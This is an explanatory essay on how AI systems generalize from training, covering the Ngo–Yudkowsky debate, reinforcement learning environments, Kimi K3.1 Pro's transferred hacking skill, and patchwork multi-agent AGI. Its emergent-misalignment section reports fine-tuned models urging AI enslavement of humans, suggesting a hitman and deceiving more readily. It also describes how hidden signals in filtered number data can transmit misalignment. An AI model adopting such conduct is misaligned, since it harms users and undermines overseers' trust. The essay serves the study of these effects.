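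Jan Betley and colleagues described a more troubling case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming. According to a fuller account by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no explanation. Afterward, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%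 with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

The researchers compared these models with several others to find the cause. Training on secure code didn't have the same effect. Neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests, or training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intent behind the answers. A programmer who secretly gives users unsafe code seems malicious, and the model may learn to act maliciously in general.

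Other training data can produce the effect. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues even produced the effect with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the results with the instruction removed. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

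These experiments strongly support Ngo's view that an AI's conduct in untrained situations depends on how it generalizes. They also show that task-specific training can have effects far outside the task when the model is broad. They give much less support to the premise about large-scale goals. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehavior as diffuse and not directed at a goal, although the models were also more willing to deceive in other tests. The effect was strongest when the test questions were formatted like the training data, and asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misbehavior in every model trained on insecure code.

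Good conduct was also fairly durable in the same experiments. The insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. GPT-4o showed little or no misalignment after training on number lists generated by a model that was told to be helpful. The original model's score of zero is also modest evidence that good conduct generalizes, because OpenAI probably didn't train it on those exact questions.

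The results show that a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior well beyond the situations they cover, so fine-tuning on real situations, as Christiano proposes, might achieve more than the number of examples would suggest. But mistakes in the examples could affect the model's behavior just as widely.

Such mistakes may be hard to undo or even notice. Betley and colleagues trained versions of a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on secure and insecure code and tested them every ten steps. The versions began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while their coding behavior had diverged earlier and continued to develop. The researchers concluded that stopping the training early would not be a simple fix. A version of Qwen that had gone through only pretraining also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on the later training that makes models helpful.

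*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a related experiment with a stricter filter. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They then removed every sequence containing a number on a list of numbers with known bad associations, including 666, 911 and 187, the section of the California penal code that covers murder. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A developer who checked that data for anything objectionable would probably have approved it.

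Researchers may be able to predict where bad conduct will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. Using activations from before the narrow fine-tuning, they could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. This suggests that the original model partly determines which kinds of conduct will change. They also varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong example.

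## How AI systems learned their tasks, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, Ngo debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the idea that AGI could threaten human existence. By Ngo's account, Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a shallow memorizer of patterns. Ngo replied in a written statement that there is a continuous spectrum from memorizing patterns to general intelligence (published with comments in Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*). He argued that to memorize more and more patterns, a system has to find what they have in common and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world.

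Ngo's 2020 spectrum was about how far a new task is from the tasks a system has practiced. The 2021 version adds an explanation of how the system might generalize to the new task. Yudkowsky accepted that memorizing more patterns takes deeper understanding, but he didn't think it followed that networks like GPT-3 could keep deepening their understanding until they generalized as well as people do from fewer examples. Ngo admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so their success is weaker evidence for his new position.

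Ngo suggested that an AI trained only to answer questions, even one that answered them at a human level, would find real-world jobs about as hard to learn as chimpanzees find science. One commenter objected that predicting the world and influencing it are probably much more alike than chimpanzee life and science are.

Ngo also expected reinforcement learning to matter. Some of it would reward AIs for bounded tasks, and some for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He called the bounded kind "task-based RL", but it could still belong to the generalization-based approach if practice on many bounded tasks helped with new ones. He worried most about training on long-term goals, but thought it was a long way off because real-world feedback is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that environments would be much of a bottleneck, since setting a hard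 problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo described generality by the range of environments a system can handle, how efficiently it learns, and how long it can act coherently. A system can rely on memorized rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but varied environments, little data or a task that lasts for months require it to get more from what it has learned. Ngo expected AIs to outperform people at many tasks lasting five minutes, an hour or possibly a day before they could do strategically vital work that takes six months or a year, such as starting a company. He guessed that each tenfold increase in duration would be about equally difficult.

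### Practice on many tasks

Later that year, Ngo told Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI systems were doing tasks less and less related to their training data. Developers have since greatly expanded the training, which makes it harder to judge how closely a task is related to it. They still pretrain models on a huge body of text, but then use reinforcement learning on a large collection of tasks, many of which a computer can score. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining.

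Such a model doesn't fit neatly into either of Ngo's approaches. It has practiced many of the tasks people give it, often extensively, as AlphaZero practiced chess. But one network learns all of them, and people also use it for tasks it wasn't trained on.

Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the task-based reading in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. An industry now builds environments, simulated workplaces with automatic scoring, to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that this training is pointless if AIs will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He took AI companies' spending on it as a sign that they expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

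Patel illustrated the effort of training AI separately for each task with the example of a biologist who spends time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that a network could easily learn this. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the same worker has other small tasks the next day, so building a training program for each case isn't worth the effort. Drexler's automated developers would reduce that effort, though they would still need examples and a way to score the results for each task.

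Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the opposite reading in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and generalized poorly to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from much broader text and began to do tasks it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line. Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as it moved from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He said the purpose of the training environments was to get broad data rather than to cover every skill.

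If Amodei is right, Patel's two options, that practice is pointless or that AGI is distant, leave out a third: practicing many tasks is how a model becomes good at learning new ones. This would fit Ngo's comparison with human evolution and childhood. Amodei placed pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and human learning, since models start as random numbers and need far more text than any person reads. He thought the closest thing to learning on the job was a trained model's use of the material in its prompt.

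The spending alone is weak evidence for either side. Patel acknowledged that it can be more efficient to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately, so a developer might pay for Excel training even if its model could learn Excel without it. His stronger argument is that most jobs depend on knowledge of a particular company, which no developer can supply in advance.

Amodei's expectation also concerned training that was still under way. In June 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, agreed with the critics that skills learned through reinforcement learning generalized poorly, but blamed the small number of environments. They estimated how much more practice it would take to match the computing budget of pretraining. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person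 would need about six years of nonstop work to do them all. If practice grows in proportion to computing power, a training run with 1,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning needs

*6 years × 1,000 = 6,000 years*

of tasks. Barnett and colleagues rounded this to about 10,000 years, because nobody knew how often future models would repeat each task. They proposed getting much of it by having AIs recreate existing software, which a computer can check by comparing the copy with the original. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a financial interest in the conclusion.

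Dividing 10,000 years evenly among 5,000 environments would give a model two years of practice in each. That is much more than most people need to learn a program, so the model's skill in those environments would still be task-based by Ngo's standard. A fair test of the generalization-based approach has to use tasks outside those environments.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

One way to measure transfer is to train two versions of a model, one with practice on a certain kind of task and one without, and test both on that task. The Chinese company Moonshot did roughly this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model released in October 2026. It has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the main difference is much more reinforcement learning, which Moonshot ran jointly across hundreds of task domains.

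As this training was scaled up, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed security-related material from the training data to limit misuse, but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

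A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of these problems within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The older K3 had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The share of the improvement that survived the removal is therefore

*(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%.*

Most of the gain didn't depend on the security material that Moonshot removed, which seems to strongly support the generalization-based reading. The support looks weaker when measured by failures. The released version failed on 19% of the problems and the version trained on that material failed on 9.5%, so direct practice cut the failures in half. The problems that remained may have been the ones that most needed specialized knowledge.

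The 83% also can't all be credited to transfer from unrelated tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from mid-training, the stage after pretraining, and from reinforcement learning, but it didn't repeat the original pretraining. The model may therefore have kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from ordinary text. Reinforcement learning could then have made that knowledge more usable by teaching the model to work through long coding problems. Some security material may also have slipped past the filter. And exploiting a flaw in a program is similar to debugging one, so the model didn't have to generalize very far.

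K3 is also a questionable starting point. British and American government testers found it far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 helped with attacks when asked, so refusals are unlikely to explain the gap. The Decoder raised the possibility of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. If K3 learned to code that way but learned little about attacks, it might have been unusually easy to improve.

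Maier concluded that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came from training on broad coding data. This conclusion is too strong for the version that scored 90.5%, whose reinforcement learning included security tasks, but more accurate for the released version. Moonshot designed and ran the test itself, and compared only two versions. The comparison is still more informative than an ordinary benchmark score, which combines practiced and transferred skill in one number.

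There is some evidence that skills also transfer between less similar tasks. When Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model on visual tasks with reinforcement learning, the model's scores also rose on two text tests of knowledge and reasoning. This gain is hard to explain as practice on the tests themselves. But it shows only that some skill carried over, not how much, which a company running a business with AI would want to know.

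### How Ngo's forecasts have done

Ngo's forecast about driving has held up well. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported that November. Waymo's cars do one job, and the company can collect an enormous amount of data for it. Ngo expected direct training to succeed first under those conditions. The cars can still fail in unusual situations. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

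However, the forecast was that the task-based approach would produce superhuman drivers before the generalization-based approach did, and a driving system can combine the two. It can use years of driving data together with a model that learned about the world from other sources. The more the system depends on that model to understand an unusual scene, the less its safety record counts as a success for direct training alone.

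Ngo had thought the task-based approach might automate most of the work in mathematics if developers could gather the right data. Chess, Go, StarCraft and protein folding had all needed much less generality than people expected, and in 2021 he made the broader prediction that this would continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of research. Yudkowsky replied that he would be "pretty fine" with something proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended.

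Several mathematical results of 2026 relied on systems much broader than a chess program. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In December, a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by a mathematician, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, also a general-purpose model. These results count against the idea that research mathematics, like Go, would be mastered by narrow systems.

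The skill may still have come from direct training. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to practice by reinforcement learning, because a computer can check many of the answers, and Amodei said this training began with mathematics competitions. A system may have had a lot of practice at proving theorems even if a particular theorem is new. Ngo seems to have been right that plentiful data would make mathematics accessible early, but he was less accurate about the kind of system that would benefit.

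Ngo's forecast about chief executives has not yet been properly tested, since that would require an AI that does the job well and some knowledge of how it learned. People who disagree about current training agree about which tasks are difficult. Barnett and colleagues doubted that AIs trained to recreate software would become good at high-level management. Amodei was almost certain about tasks with checkable results but had a little doubt about tasks without them, such as planning a mission to Mars. This agreement supports the first part of Ngo's argument, that nobody can easily train an AI directly on a chief executive's work.

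There is less evidence for the other part, that skills learned elsewhere will fill the gap. Patel suggested that Amodei wouldn't emphasize checkable tasks if models generalized well. Amodei answered that models were already generalizing substantially from checkable tasks to other tasks, but he gave no figures. A useful trial would have an AI run a kind of business absent from its training and measure how much better it did after practicing on similar businesses. Without that comparison, a profitable AI manager could be a success for either the task-based or the generalization-based approach.

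Ngo's 2022 description of generality provides useful intermediate tests. If an AI that practiced on hour-long tasks could also manage unfamiliar week-long projects, that would support the step his argument most depends on. If developers had to collect new training data at each length, training an AI to do a chief executive's job would again be limited by the shortage of examples that Ngo described in 2020.

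### Many agents or one

In 2019, Drexler expressed doubts about using reinforcement learning to teach a single system both conversation and driving. Training one model across hundreds of domains goes against those doubts, and Moonshot reported stable returns from training on its domains together. However, its domains were all tasks for a language model, so they had more in common than conversation and driving do.

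Drexler's other idea, that general capability could come from many systems working together, has found new support. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that safety researchers have paid too little attention to the patchwork AGI hypothesis. On this view, general capability first appears in a group of AI agents that individually fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools. The group might do something that none of its members could do alone.

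The hypothesis resembles Comprehensive AI Services, but it is about agents that communicate and trade with one another, whereas Drexler emphasized services for bounded tasks. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to place such agents in virtual economies that are closed or only partly open to the outside world. Market rules would govern transactions, and overseers could audit the agents and track their reputations. Checking each agent separately would not be enough, because a group can cause harm that no single member would.

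In his interview with Filan, Ngo had set different priorities, advising that people solve alignment for a single AI system before addressing groups of AIs. He expected a single system to be more efficient than many separate ones, because end-to-end training adjusts all its parts to work together. If that system was aligned, he expected a collection of its copies to be aligned too. He thought interactions among many systems would make safety harder to achieve, and that nobody should rely on those interactions for safety.

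The better advice depends partly on how the agents differ. A group of separately trained specialists could be general even if each member was narrow, and testing one would reveal little about the others. If the agents are copies of one broad model with different instructions and tools, much of the group's generality is already in that model, so testing it is a sensible place to start. But copies that behave well alone could still interact badly.

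Patel described an arrangement between these two, which he credited to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents with a common core of reasoning ability would do different jobs, learn from them, and send what they learned to a central model, which would combine it. Each agent could be as specialized as one of Drexler's services, while the central model would learn from far more jobs than any person has held, perhaps including the rare ones for which Ngo thought there would never be enough data. Patel expected this kind of continual learning to improve gradually, and thought AIs would need another five to ten years to do it as well as people.
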